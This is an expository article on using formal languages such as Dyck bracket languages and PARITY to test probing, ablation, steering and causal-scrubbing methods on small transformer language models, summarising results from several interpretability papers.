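# Formal languages as test tasks for steering and controlling transformer language models

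## Formal languages, transformers and ways of changing a model's output

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, defined by exact rules. Examples include the set of correctly nested bracket strings and the set of bit strings with an even number of 1s. Linguists and computer scientists have used formal languages as simplified models of syntax since the 1950s. More recently, researchers have used them to test transformers, the neural network design behind today's large language models. A researcher writes a grammar, samples strings from it, trains a small transformer to predict each next symbol, and then tries to make the trained model produce a chosen kind of output.

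Formal languages are attractive test tasks because researchers can check without dispute whether steering worked. When someone edits a chatbot to make it more polite, people or other models have to judge the replies, and the judges disagree. For brackets, a short program can decide whether a string is valid and compute the nesting depth at each position, which brackets are still open and which symbols may legally come next. The researcher therefore knows both the correct answer and the hidden variables that a competent model has to track. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, call bracket languages a "useful sandbox" because they have the long-range dependencies and tree-like structure of natural and programming languages. Bracket strings have no meaning, though, and how far results on them carry over to ordinary text is a separate question.

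### Languages, automata and grammars

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as {0, 1}. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, such as 1101, and ε stands for the empty string. A language is any set of strings over the alphabet, such as {0, 01, 011}. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) defines a recogniser as a function that returns 1 on every string in the language and 0 on all others.

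The simplest useful recogniser is a finite automaton, which has finitely many states, a start state, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. It accepts a string if it finishes in an accepting state. Two states are enough for PARITY, the set of bit strings with an even number of 1s. The automaton starts in the accepting state, "even". Each 1 switches it between "even" and "odd", and each 0 leaves it unchanged. On 1101 it moves through odd, even, even and odd, so it rejects the string. A language is regular if some finite automaton recognises it. Regular expressions describe the same class of languages using union, concatenation and the star, which stands for any number of repetitions.

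Some regular languages are easier for transformers than others, and this is related to whether describing them requires the star operation. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) restates the standard definition that a regular language is star-free if an expression with union, concatenation and complement, but no star, can describe it. The language of strings made only of 1s is star-free, even though it is usually written 1\*, because it is the complement of "anything, then a 0, then anything". PARITY is not star-free, since it requires counting modulo two.

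A context-free grammar can also describe nested structure. It has terminal symbols, which appear in finished strings, and nonterminal symbols, which must all be replaced before a string is finished. Each rule replaces one nonterminal with a string. For example, with the start symbol S and the rules S → (S)S, S → [S]S and S → ε, where ε is the empty string, the grammar produces ([]) by rewriting S as (S)S, then as ([S]S)S, and then replacing every remaining S with ε.

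A probabilistic context-free grammar, or PCFG, assigns probabilities to the rules. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, uses the grammar above with probability p/2 for each bracket rule and 1 − p for S → ε. Generating a string with n bracket pairs takes n bracket rules and n + 1 uses of S → ε, so its probability is (p/2)^n (1 − p)^(n+1). With p = 0.4, the string () has probability 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.072, and ([]) has probability 0.00864. The average number of pairs is p/(1 − 2p), which is 2 for this p. At p = 0.5 or above, the average length is infinite, so people who sample from such grammars keep p low.

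A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random source whose states an observer cannot see. Suppose it has two states, A and B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. State A emits 0 with probability 0.8, and B emits 0 with probability 0.2. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a 0 should assign A a probability of 0.8. After allowing for a possible switch, that probability falls to 0.74, and the chance that the next symbol is 0 is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. The best predictor of such a source therefore has to track a probability distribution over states, rather than a single state as a finite automaton does.

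### Brackets, depth and the stack

Dyck-k is the language of correctly nested strings with k types of bracket. The standard checker uses a stack. It pushes each opening bracket onto the stack, and at each closing bracket it pops the top item and checks that the types match. The depth at a position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets, which equals the height of the stack. The steps for the string `([{}])` are as follows.

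| Symbol read | Action | Stack, bottom to top | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | push | `(` | 1 |
| `[` | push | `( [` | 2 |
| `{` | push | `( [ {` | 3 |
| `}` | pop `{` | `( [` | 2 |
| `]` | pop `[` | `(` | 1 |
| `)` | pop `(` | empty | 0 |

With two bracket types, depth alone doesn't determine whether a string is valid. The depth of `([)]` runs 1, 2, 1, 0, so it never goes negative and ends at zero, but the string is not in Dyck-2 because the round bracket closes while the square one is still open. It belongs to Shuffle-2, the language of strings made by interleaving two balanced strings, one per bracket type, in any order. Modelling Shuffle-k requires only k counters, while Dyck-k also requires keeping track of the order of the open brackets.

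Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, introduced the variant Dyck-(k,m), which allows at most m open brackets at any time. Their reason was linguistic: clauses nested inside the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep in real sentences. (Notation varies. In Li, White and colleagues (2024), *A Transformer with Stack Attention*, Dyck-n means depth at most n.)

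The bound makes Dyck-(k,m) regular, because an automaton can recognise the language with one state per possible stack, plus an accept state and a reject state. With k bracket types and at most m open brackets, there are k^i stacks of each height i from 0 to m, or 1 + k + … + k^m in all. For k = 2 and m = 3, that is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 stacks, so the automaton has 17 states. Hewitt and colleagues give the total number of states as k^(m+1) + 1, which is exact for k = 2 but too high for larger k.

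Without the bound, Dyck-2 is not regular, meaning that no finite automaton can recognize it. Suppose u and u′ are two different sequences of n opening brackets, and s is the closing sequence that matches u. Then u followed by s is valid, but u′ followed by s is not, so an automaton that recognizes the language must be in different states after u and after u′. With two bracket types there are 2^n such opening sequences, which exceeds any fixed number of states when n is large enough. Hewitt and colleagues use the same argument to show that any architecture needs at least m log₂ k bits of memory for the bounded language.

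Bracket languages also represent context-free languages more broadly. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that every context-free language can be obtained from some Dyck-k by intersecting it with a regular language and then rewriting symbols.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer turns each symbol of its input into a vector that encodes the symbol and its position. It then passes all the vectors through a series of layers. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, write a layer as two additions, leaving out the normalisation steps:

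h ← h + attention(h), then h ← h + feedforward(h).

The residual stream is the running vector h at each position. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a change to h at one layer reaches all later layers.

Attention moves information between positions. Linear maps turn the vector at each position i into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The score between positions i and j is q_i · k_j / √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. A softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights that sum to one, and the output at i is the weighted sum of the values. Language models apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that each prediction depends only on the symbols before it. The feedforward step then works on each position separately. After the last layer, a linear map and another softmax turn h into a probability for each possible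 next symbol.

### What transformers can recognise

Asking why steering fails on a bracket language only makes sense if a transformer can represent that language. Hahn gave the early negative results, starting with hard attention, a simplification in which each head attends only to its highest-scoring position. For any such transformer, a small fraction of the input symbols can be fixed so that the output depends on at most c of the rest, where c does not grow with the input length. Flipping any bit changes the correct answer for PARITY, so the transformer must get some long strings wrong. The same argument applies to Dyck-1. It does not rule out the all-1s language, because one head that attends to any 0 is enough to recognize it.

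The result for ordinary softmax attention is weaker. Hahn showed that changing a single symbol other than the last one changes the final vector by an amount that shrinks like 1/n with the input length n. Cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability of the correct next symbol) therefore approaches chance level on PARITY as inputs get longer, and on Dyck-2 it stays a fixed amount above the optimum. This assumes that no component amplifies small differences without limit as inputs grow.

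Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, built two networks for the case where depth has a bound D. A hard-attention network with D + 1 layers recognises the language, and a softmax network with only two layers generates it. The softmax network's first layer averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing bracket, which gives depth divided by position. This ratio doesn't identify the depth, since it equals 1 after both `(` and `([{`. A feedforward step with layer normalisation, which rescales vectors and can amplify small differences, turns it into a point on a circle with a different angle for each depth. The second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After `([{}`, the depth is 2 and that bracket is `[`, so the only legal closing symbol is `]`.

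The construction needs numerical precision that grows with log n, and it proves only that suitable weights exist. Training can find such weights, at least with the right position encoding. Yao and colleagues trained models on Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 symbols and tested them on strings of 701 to 1,400. Models that received position as a single scaled number stayed near-perfect at closing brackets, while those with the usual sine-and-cosine or learned encodings failed on the longer strings. With the scaled number, accuracy on the longer strings stayed above 94% across languages with up to 128 bracket types and depths up to 15.

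*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys later, more precise results on which languages transformers can recognise. Decoders with hard attention and no position codes recognise exactly the star-free languages, which fits Hahn's contrast between the all-1s language and PARITY. Softmax transformers with a fixed number of layers and precision of order log n recognise only languages in TC⁰, the class that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can decide with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate symbols before it answers, raises this upper bound. With polynomially many steps, transformers with an averaging form of hard attention recognise exactly the languages decidable in polynomial time. Whether that class is larger than TC⁰ was still open in August 2026.

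Jerad and colleagues add that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot recognise every regular language, if a standard conjecture about circuits holds. A transformer can recognise every context-free language if it repeats some layers about log N times on an input of length N and has blank padding symbols appended as working space. The general construction needs a lot of padding, on the order of N⁶ symbols, or about 10¹² for a string of length 100. If the grammar gives each string only one parse, on the order of N³ symbols are enough, with somewhat more looping. In their experiments, looping and padding raised accuracy by 4 to 8 points on harder languages such as Dyck-2 and palindromes.

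Two transformer layers can be enough for bracket languages of bounded depth. If an edit fails to steer a model that handles such a language well, a lack of expressive power is unlikely to be the cause.

### Reading and changing what the model computes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen variable from the vector h. Probes are usually linear, predicting the variable as w · h + b, with w and b fitted on many positions where the true value, such as the depth, is known. An accurate probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it.

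Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses the information in a vector. For example, a researcher can run the model on `([]` and on `{[]`. The last two symbols are the same, but the next closing bracket must be `)` in the first case and `}` in the second. The researcher then copies the vector at the last position of the second run into the first run, at some layer, and lets the computation continue. If the prediction changes from `)` to `}`, that vector carries the identity of the open bracket in a form that later layers use. If the prediction stays the same, the information travels by some other route or enters at a later layer.

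There are four broad ways to change what comes out.

*Ablation* removes something. Researchers may switch off a whole attention head, or they may remove one direction from the residual stream. For a unit vector w the formula is

h′ = h − (w · h)w.

Since w · w = 1, we get w · h′ = 0. For example, if h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then w · h = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). A probe along w now returns the same value for every input. Other directions may still hold the same information, and later layers may restore it.

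*Addition* changes h to h′ = h + av, where v is a steering vector and a sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average h on strings with the wanted property minus the average on strings without it. Another source is sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many candidate directions without labels. Addition raises the reading along w by a(w · v) in every context, even where no change is needed. A separate question is how many different outputs addition can produce.

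*Fine-tuning* changes the weights by continuing training on new examples. Each step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The change is permanent and can affect every input, including those very different from the new examples.

*Constrained decoding* restricts the choice of symbols without changing the network. An automaton tracks which symbols are legal, and at each step the decoder sets the probability of every illegal symbol to zero and rescales the others. Suppose that after `([` the model gives probability 0.2 to each opening bracket, 0.5 to `]` and 0.1 to `)`. The decoder removes `)` and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.9, which gives 0.22 for each opening bracket and 0.56 for `]`. Any string that ends at a legal stopping point is valid, however badly the model has learned the language.

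### Scoring the result

The most obvious score is the share of complete outputs that are valid. It is stricter than the per-symbol accuracy that many papers report. If a model picks the right closing bracket 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all the brackets right in a string with fifty closing brackets only about 22% of the time.

Validity can also be badly misleading. A model that always prints `()` scores 100%, because every string it produces is valid, but it has learned almost nothing about the language. Hewitt and colleagues' definition excludes this model. Under their definition, a model generates a language only if, for some threshold above zero, the strings whose every symbol gets at least that probability are exactly the strings of the language. The constant model covers only one of infinitely many strings. Asking it to complete a prefix such as `([` would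 also reveal the problem, since `([()` is not balanced.

Another score is the share of outputs that hit the target, for example "valid and reaching depth 3". The constant model gets zero. If an edit makes 900 of 1,000 outputs reach depth 3 but only 600 of those are valid, the score is 60%. Reporting 90% would count 300 invalid strings as successes, such as those that open brackets without closing them.

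A model can still hit the target every time by repeating a single string, so researchers also compare its outputs with the intended distribution. For a formal language, that distribution is known exactly. Wen and colleagues, for example, sample bracket strings by opening a new bracket with fixed probability q, except that a bracket must open at depth zero and one must close at maximum depth. With two bracket types, q = 0.5 and a maximum depth of at least 3, the correct prediction after `([` is 0.25 for each opening bracket, 0.5 for `]` and 0 for `)`. One measure of the mismatch is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and ranges from 0 to 1. Against the PCFG with p = 0.4, the constant model scores 1 − 0.072 = 0.928, close to the worst possible. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the log ratio of two probabilities, is infinite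 if the average is taken over the grammar's strings, because the model gives most of them probability zero. If the average is taken over the model's own output, the divergence is only ln(1/0.072), about 2.6, so it matters which direction a paper reports.

The remaining measure is side effects, or unintended changes. A vector meant to deepen the nesting may also double the length of the strings or make square brackets disappear. A researcher can compare statistics such as string length and bracket counts before and after the edit, and check how much next-symbol predictions changed on inputs that the edit should not have affected.

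## Bracket models: information that can be read but is not used

An accurate probe does not show that a network uses the information the probe reads, and bracket languages are well suited to testing whether it does. Two 2026 papers report removing depth information from small bracket transformers. One model was almost unaffected, while the other got nearly every string wrong. The most likely explanation is that the two tasks require different outputs, only one of which depends directly on depth.

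### Depth is readable in counter languages

Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers with four attention heads on Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. The model scores each bracket symbol separately from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the symbol may come next. For example, after `([)` in Shuffle-2, the correct predictions are `(`, `[` and `]`.

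They trained one probe per stack to predict that stack's depth from the final vector at each position. A probe with enough capacity can memorise its training data, so they also trained control probes on randomised depth labels. The real probes, even the linear ones, were accurate, while the controls stayed near chance. As a further check, they ran the same probes on a transformer whose weights they compiled from a hand-written Dyck-1 program. The probes recovered depth there too, as expected.

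Tiwari and colleagues make no claim that the models use these depth variables, and they name this as the main limitation of their study.

### A model that looks up the matching bracket

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied the causal question in a different language, Dyck-(20,10), which has 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. Their transformers have two layers with one attention head each. The main score is long-distance accuracy, measured at closing brackets at least 10 positions after their matching opening bracket. The base models scored between 98.2% and 100%. Four harder variants, with up to 40 bracket types and depths up to 18, all scored above 99.8%.

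They looked for three variables: depth, the top of the stack, and distance, which is the number of steps between two symbols in the tree that the nesting defines.

The evidence that these variables are readable is stronger for depth than for distance. On ordinary test strings from the base model, the depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth and explained 44% of its variance (R² = 0.44). In the harder variants, R² was between 0.71 and 0.89. For distance, the correlation was 0.35 and R² was −0.17, so the probe did worse than always guessing the average. Sharma and colleagues prefer correlation because depth and distance have a different scale in longer or deeper strings, which distorts R². That doesn't explain a negative R² on ordinary test strings, so calling distance "decodable" in this model overstates the evidence.

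The top of the stack is much clearer. At a closing bracket, the second layer's head puts at least about 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket, compared with about 1.3% under uniform attention. A linear probe also reads the bracket's type from the final vector with 100% accuracy, including on strings longer or deeper than those used to fit it.

### Masking, ablation and patching

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the model needs this attention link by masking it, so that the closing position could no longer attend to its partner. Long-distance accuracy on the harder variants fell by 0.967 on average. Masking a random link lowered accuracy by 0.014, but this is a weak comparison because nearly all the attention goes to one position, leaving almost none for a random link.

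Without this one link, the model seems to have no information about which bracket to close. Its accuracy is about 4.6% with 20 bracket types, 3.3% with 30, and 2.2% to 2.7% with 40, close to the 5%, 3.3% and 2.5% expected from picking a type at random.

Removing the depth direction from the residual stream cost the harder variants nothing.

Activation patching also suggested that the lookup happens in the second layer's attention. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of one opening bracket, kept the cases where this made the model predict the wrong closing bracket, and copied vectors from the original run into the altered one. At the closing position, copying the vector from just before the second layer's attention repaired none of the predictions, while copying it from just after repaired all of them.

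The architecture guarantees the second number, a perfect score. After the point where that score is measured, the model applies only a feedforward step and the output map, both of which work on this position alone, so restoring the original vector must restore the original output. Sharma and colleagues themselves call the score an architectural identity. The failure just before attention is more informative, because it shows that the bracket's type has not yet reached the closing position. In one additional training run, the model reached similar accuracy but did the lookup in the first layer, an example of the multiple solutions that Wen and colleagues studied.

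### Why a harmless ablation proves little

Long-distance accuracy only measures whether the model closes the right type of bracket, so it can't show that the model stores depth without using it. Depth matters for other predictions in this language, because a string may end only at depth 0 and no bracket may open at the maximum depth. A model that lost track of depth could get both of these predictions wrong and still have perfect long-distance accuracy.

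The ablation method also fails a test in the same paper. When Sharma and colleagues removed the direction that their probe had found for the top-of-stack type, accuracy fell far less than when they masked the attention link. They take this to mean that the model uses the stack top in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. That explanation is incomplete, because the output map receives only the final vector, which must therefore contain the type of bracket to close. If the predictions survive the ablation, enough of that information must remain. Ablating depth could also leave enough information about depth for the model to use.

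*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how general this problem is. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. Even though y is still present, accuracy collapses if later layers use the first coordinate. If they use the second, accuracy does not change.

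Jiang trained four-layer transformers to output the depth of Dyck-2 strings. Removing the direction a probe used to read depth reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, yet a newly fitted probe still read depth perfectly from the altered activations. Jiang then repeatedly fitted a new probe to what remained and removed its direction. Removing 32 of 128 dimensions this way eliminated 83% of the model's accuracy above chance, while removing 32 random dimensions eliminated 4%. Therefore, neither a large accuracy drop nor a near-zero one after a single ablation proves whether a model needs a variable.

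### Random subspaces do more damage

Sharma and colleagues also removed larger subspaces aligned with the distance probe and, for comparison, random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. Removing the random subspaces reduced accuracy far more. The table gives the change in accuracy for the base model, whose vectors have 64 dimensions.

| Dimensions removed | Distance subspace | Random subspace |
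|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Removing a random subspace, normally expected to be the harmless control, can damage a small network because many features share few dimensions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, for a much larger model, that removing any subspace destroys some information when features share dimensions in this way. The final vector in this bracket model has to separate 20 closing brackets within 64 dimensions, so removing a random subspace will usually blur some of those distinctions. The distance probe is fitted to a geometry common to all bracket types, so its directions may overlap little with those that separate types. This would explain the results in the table, but it is an inference.

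Another possible explanation is that, although the two subspaces have the same number of dimensions, the activations vary much less along the distance subspace, so removing it hardly changes the vectors. Comparing the distance subspace with random directions of equal variance, as Jiang does for single directions, would help to separate the two explanations. A similar pattern appeared when Jiang fine-tuned the pretrained transformer Pythia-160M on PARITY. In 10 of 12 layers, removing the probe's own direction did no more damage than removing a random one.

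At 16 and 32 dimensions, the distance subspace is no longer harmless, and results vary widely between runs (the standard deviation is about 0.45 at both sizes). The claim that distance does not affect behaviour therefore holds only for the smallest subspaces.

### Attention may use the geometry before the output does

Another experiment suggests that the model does use the decoded directions, but earlier, when it computes attention weights. Sharma and colleagues mapped the probe's subspace through the linear maps that produce the queries and keys, removed the resulting directions from both, and recomputed the attention weights. The share of attention on the correct opening bracket fell by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89 when they removed 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. Keeping only those directions also harmed the lookup, so attention also depends on other information.

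This fits the two-layer construction that Yao and colleagues proved possible, in which the first layer computes depth and the second uses it to find the last open bracket. Once the second layer has copied that bracket's type to the closing position, the model no longer needs depth to choose the right closing bracket. A probe on the final vector might then be reading depth information left over from an earlier step.

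The evidence is only suggestive. Sharma and colleagues compare these drops with the weak effects of residual-stream ablation, but not with the effect of removing random query and key directions. That control matters because removing random subspaces from the residual stream did so much damage.

### The subject–verb agreement task

Sharma and colleagues also trained the same small architecture on template sentences. Each sentence had one subject, up to three prepositional phrases containing distracting nouns, and a final marker where the model had to choose a singular or plural verb. Four training runs reached 99.2% to 99.4% accuracy, regardless of the number of distractors. In three of them, masking the link from the verb position to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance level, about 50%. The fourth run split the lookup between two layers, and accuracy collapsed only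 when they masked the link in both.

The subject-verb agreement experiment replicates the attention result, but not the finding that readable information goes unused. A probe reads the subject's grammatical number with at least 99% accuracy, and the model needs that information to choose the verb. The other probe, for the number of distractors, fails on unfamiliar sentences (R² = −12.3). Sharma and colleagues say that the readable variables are not causally necessary here either, but they report no residual-stream ablation for this task to support that conclusion. The templates also remove the redundant cues of ordinary English, so the model has to retrieve one word.

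In some pretrained models, by contrast, the direction from which subject number can be read is part of the mechanism for verb agreement. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) edited a linear encoding of number in BERT and changed the model's verb choices in predictable ways. The encoding is at the subject in the first layer and at the verb in the last, but in the middle layers it spreads over several positions, especially when a sentence has more than one cue to number. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) traces the same signal in another pretrained model to one attention head, which writes the subject's number into a single direction that later neurons read. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also finds one head that carries the number feature to the verb position in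 Pythia-1B.

### When removing depth destroys accuracy

*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) returns to the one-layer models of Tiwari and colleagues and adds the missing causal test, on Shuffle-k with k up to 8. The models get every validation string right. Linear depth probes beat their controls by 49 percentage points on Dyck-1 and by 86 points on one of the six stacks in Shuffle-6.

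A depth probe has one row of weights for each possible depth. Singh used singular value decomposition to find the direction that accounts for most of this weight matrix. He then ablated it from the final vector at strengths from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete removal) in steps of 0.25. At full strength, the share of strings with every position correct fell to nearly zero. Removing random directions had no effect.

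The share of correct positions fell much less. A position counts as correct only if the model gets the whole set of legal symbols right, and a string counts as correct only if all its positions are, so moderate damage to one stack is enough to make nearly every string incorrect.

Singh edited only the final vector and passed the result straight to the output map. The experiment therefore shows that the output map relies on this direction, but not that the attention or feedforward steps use depth. Singh also infers from the sharp collapse that the model has no alternative encoding of depth, but this doesn't follow. As Jiang's two-coordinate example shows, the final vector could contain a second copy that the output map, whose weights are fixed, doesn't read.

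### Do the two results conflict?

Probably not, though this is an inference that neither paper tests.

The two studies may not differ in where they edit the model. Sharma and colleagues fitted their probes to the output of the final block, and their ablation appears to act there too, as Singh's does.

Legal closing brackets depend directly on depth in Shuffle-k but not in Dyck-(20,10). In Shuffle-k, opening brackets are always legal, and a closing bracket is legal exactly when the depth of its own stack is above zero. The output map is linear, so it can get the closing brackets right only if it is an accurate linear test of whether each depth is zero. A depth probe fitted to the same vector will probably find a similar direction, and removing that direction damages the test. In Dyck-(20,10), choosing a closing bracket requires the type of the last open bracket. Depth helps the model find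 that bracket but doesn't determine its type. For example, the depth is 2 after `([`, `([{}` and `({`, but the first two need `]` and the third needs `}`.

Some of Jiang's experiments support this interpretation. Jiang trained four-layer transformers on identical Dyck-2 strings, some to predict the depth and others to predict the type of the top bracket. At the third layer, a probe read the top bracket's type with 96% accuracy from the models trained on type and 54% from those trained on depth (chance is 50%). The information these models keep in readable form therefore depends heavily on what they have to output. The difference disappeared in models with 1.4 billion parameters once Jiang compared them at equal task accuracy, so it may be specific to small networks.

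A direct test would be to remove depth information from a Dyck-(20,10) model and measure whether it still ends strings only at depth 0 and stops opening brackets at depth 10. If the explanation is right, those predictions should get worse, but the model should still choose the correct closing bracket.

### A good probe direction can be a poor control direction

Steering adds a direction, and the ablation results only partly show what effect that would have. If the output map is a matrix W, removing a unit direction w from h changes the output scores by −(w · h)Ww, while adding w with strength a changes them by aWw. An ablation can be harmless because Ww is close to zero, in which case w is useless for steering at that point. It can also be harmless because w · h is close to zero, and then adding w might still have a large effect. Sharma's depth result doesn't distinguish these cases.

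The best directions for probing and steering can also differ for a statistical reason. Suppose the activations are h = (y + n, n), where y is the property of interest and n is unrelated noise. The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise and leaves y. But a change in y moves only the first coordinate, while adding the probe direction also moves the second. The difference between the average activations with and without the property points along (1, 0), which is the direction needed for steering.

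In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared how well different directions steer three instruction-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The directions ranged from a noise-cancelling probe to the plain difference of averages. They were compared at an equal side effect, defined as the average change in next-word predictions on neutral text. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of averages did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, so the gap depends on the property.

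Restricting the probe can narrow the gap between detection and steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes probes confined to directions that have a large causal effect on later computation. These steered substantially better than ordinary probes, particularly in early and middle layers, while their median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Sparse autoencoder features can also be readable without being causal, so it is worth testing whether they affect later computation too.

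A vector can also steer a model even when it can't be read directly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, when added to its activations. Some steered with more than 90% accuracy even though translating them directly into output words gave incoherent results. Someone who chose steering vectors by readability would have rejected these.

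## Bracket models that reach the same accuracy by different algorithms

Some bracket models use a single attention head to look up the last open bracket. Others are just as accurate but attend to different positions, or follow another rule that happens to fit the training data. Accuracy on familiar strings doesn't reveal which algorithm a model has learned. An edit designed to control a model that uses one algorithm may do nothing, or do harm, in a model that uses another.

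### Matched brackets have to cancel out

Wen and colleagues worked out what two-layer transformers must have in common to predict bounded-depth bracket strings perfectly. They assume a minimal first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. The second layer then has to find the type of the last unclosed bracket.

Let s(x, q) be the attention score that the current closing bracket q gives to an earlier bracket x. The balance condition concerns any matched pair, an opening bracket o and its partner c:

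s(o, q) − s(c, q) is the same for every closing bracket q.

The condition follows from the idea that a closed pair should have no effect on later predictions. Attention adds up value vectors v, each weighted by the exponential of its score, and layer normalisation then rescales the total. The pair therefore has no effect if

exp(s(o, q)) v(o) + exp(s(c, q)) v(c) = 0.

The two value vectors must point in opposite directions, and the weights must compensate for any difference in their lengths. For example, if v(c) is twice as long as v(o), the opening bracket needs twice the weight of the matching closing bracket. The lengths don't depend on q, so the ratio of the weights can't either, which gives the balance condition.

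Wen and colleagues prove that perfect prediction requires the contributions of a matched pair to cancel by inserting the same pair repeatedly. The prefixes `([]` and `{[]` need different closing brackets, however many copies of `[]` follow the first symbol. Suppose each copy leaves a nonzero remainder r. After β copies the total is u + βr, where u carries the information about the open bracket. Normalisation keeps only the direction of this total, which approaches the direction of r as β grows. The model would then make nearly the same prediction for both prefixes, and at least one prediction would be wrong. The proof assumes that the model is optimal at every length and that every bracket has a nonzero value vector. For models that are only nearly optimal on strings of length N, a weaker version limits the remainder to an amount that shrinks like 1/N.

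Conversely, if the condition holds and the first-layer vectors are linearly independent, one can choose value vectors that make every matched pair cancel, leaving only the unclosed brackets in the total. A six-layer feedforward network can then compute the correct prediction from that total.

The condition constrains how the score gap between partners varies with q, but does not determine which positions get the most attention. Even uniform attention satisfies it, since every gap is zero. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer model with uniform attention can generate the language at any length, and the uniform-attention models they trained were more than 99% accurate.

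They also prove a similar result for weights. Deleting weights from a large enough random transformer in two different ways can produce close approximations of two different target models, with any one chosen weight matrix identical in both. Someone who inspected only that matrix could not tell the two models apart.

### How much trained models vary

These theorems show that varied solutions exist, but not that training produces them. To check, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head transformers on Dyck-(2,4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols. All predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, yet few had the expected pattern of attention to the last open bracket. The researchers also measured the sum of squared differences between attention matrices from 40 random initialisations on one fixed prefix. The average was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with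 2.85 for purely random attention patterns.

With a minimal first layer, the average difference between initialisations fell to 0.24. The balance theorem describes this setting, so the freedom it allows in the second layer may not explain most of the variation in ordinary models. Some of that variation probably comes from differences in what the first layer learns. Changing the learning rate or the first-layer embedding still produced very different patterns.

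Tidy attention patterns can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy its input, and it seemed to attend only to closing brackets, which does not help with copying. The model could pass each symbol along the residual stream without using attention.

These results show that one attention pattern or one weight matrix isn't enough to identify a model's algorithm without further tests. Wen and colleagues note that studying how a particular model's parts work together could still reveal its algorithm. They also trained models to meet the balance condition more closely by penalizing any change in predictions when a block of matched brackets came before the string. This reduced violations of the condition and improved accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length.

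### Testing an explanation by resampling activations

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to test explanations of a whole model. One of its test cases was a three-layer transformer with two heads per layer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced.

The researchers hypothesized that the model combines two tests. The count test checks that the string has as many opening as closing parentheses. The horizon test checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. This model scans from right to left, which works equally well. They believed that two heads carry the result of the count test to the output and a third carries that of the horizon test.

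If this hypothesis is right, replacing a count head's output with its output on any other string that has the same count result should not hurt performance. Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps at once. For each test string, the researchers took the count heads' outputs from random strings with the same result on the count test. They did the same for the horizon head. They took everything that was unimportant under the hypothesis from an unrelated random string. They then measured how much of the original performance remained, on a scale where the intact model scores 100% and a model with randomly shuffled outputs scores 0%.

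The table also includes a constant guess for comparison. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so the best such guess gives every string a 26% chance of being balanced.

| Version | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Count heads and horizon head | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Same, but count heads also check that the first symbol is `(` | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
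| Detailed account of how these heads get their inputs | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

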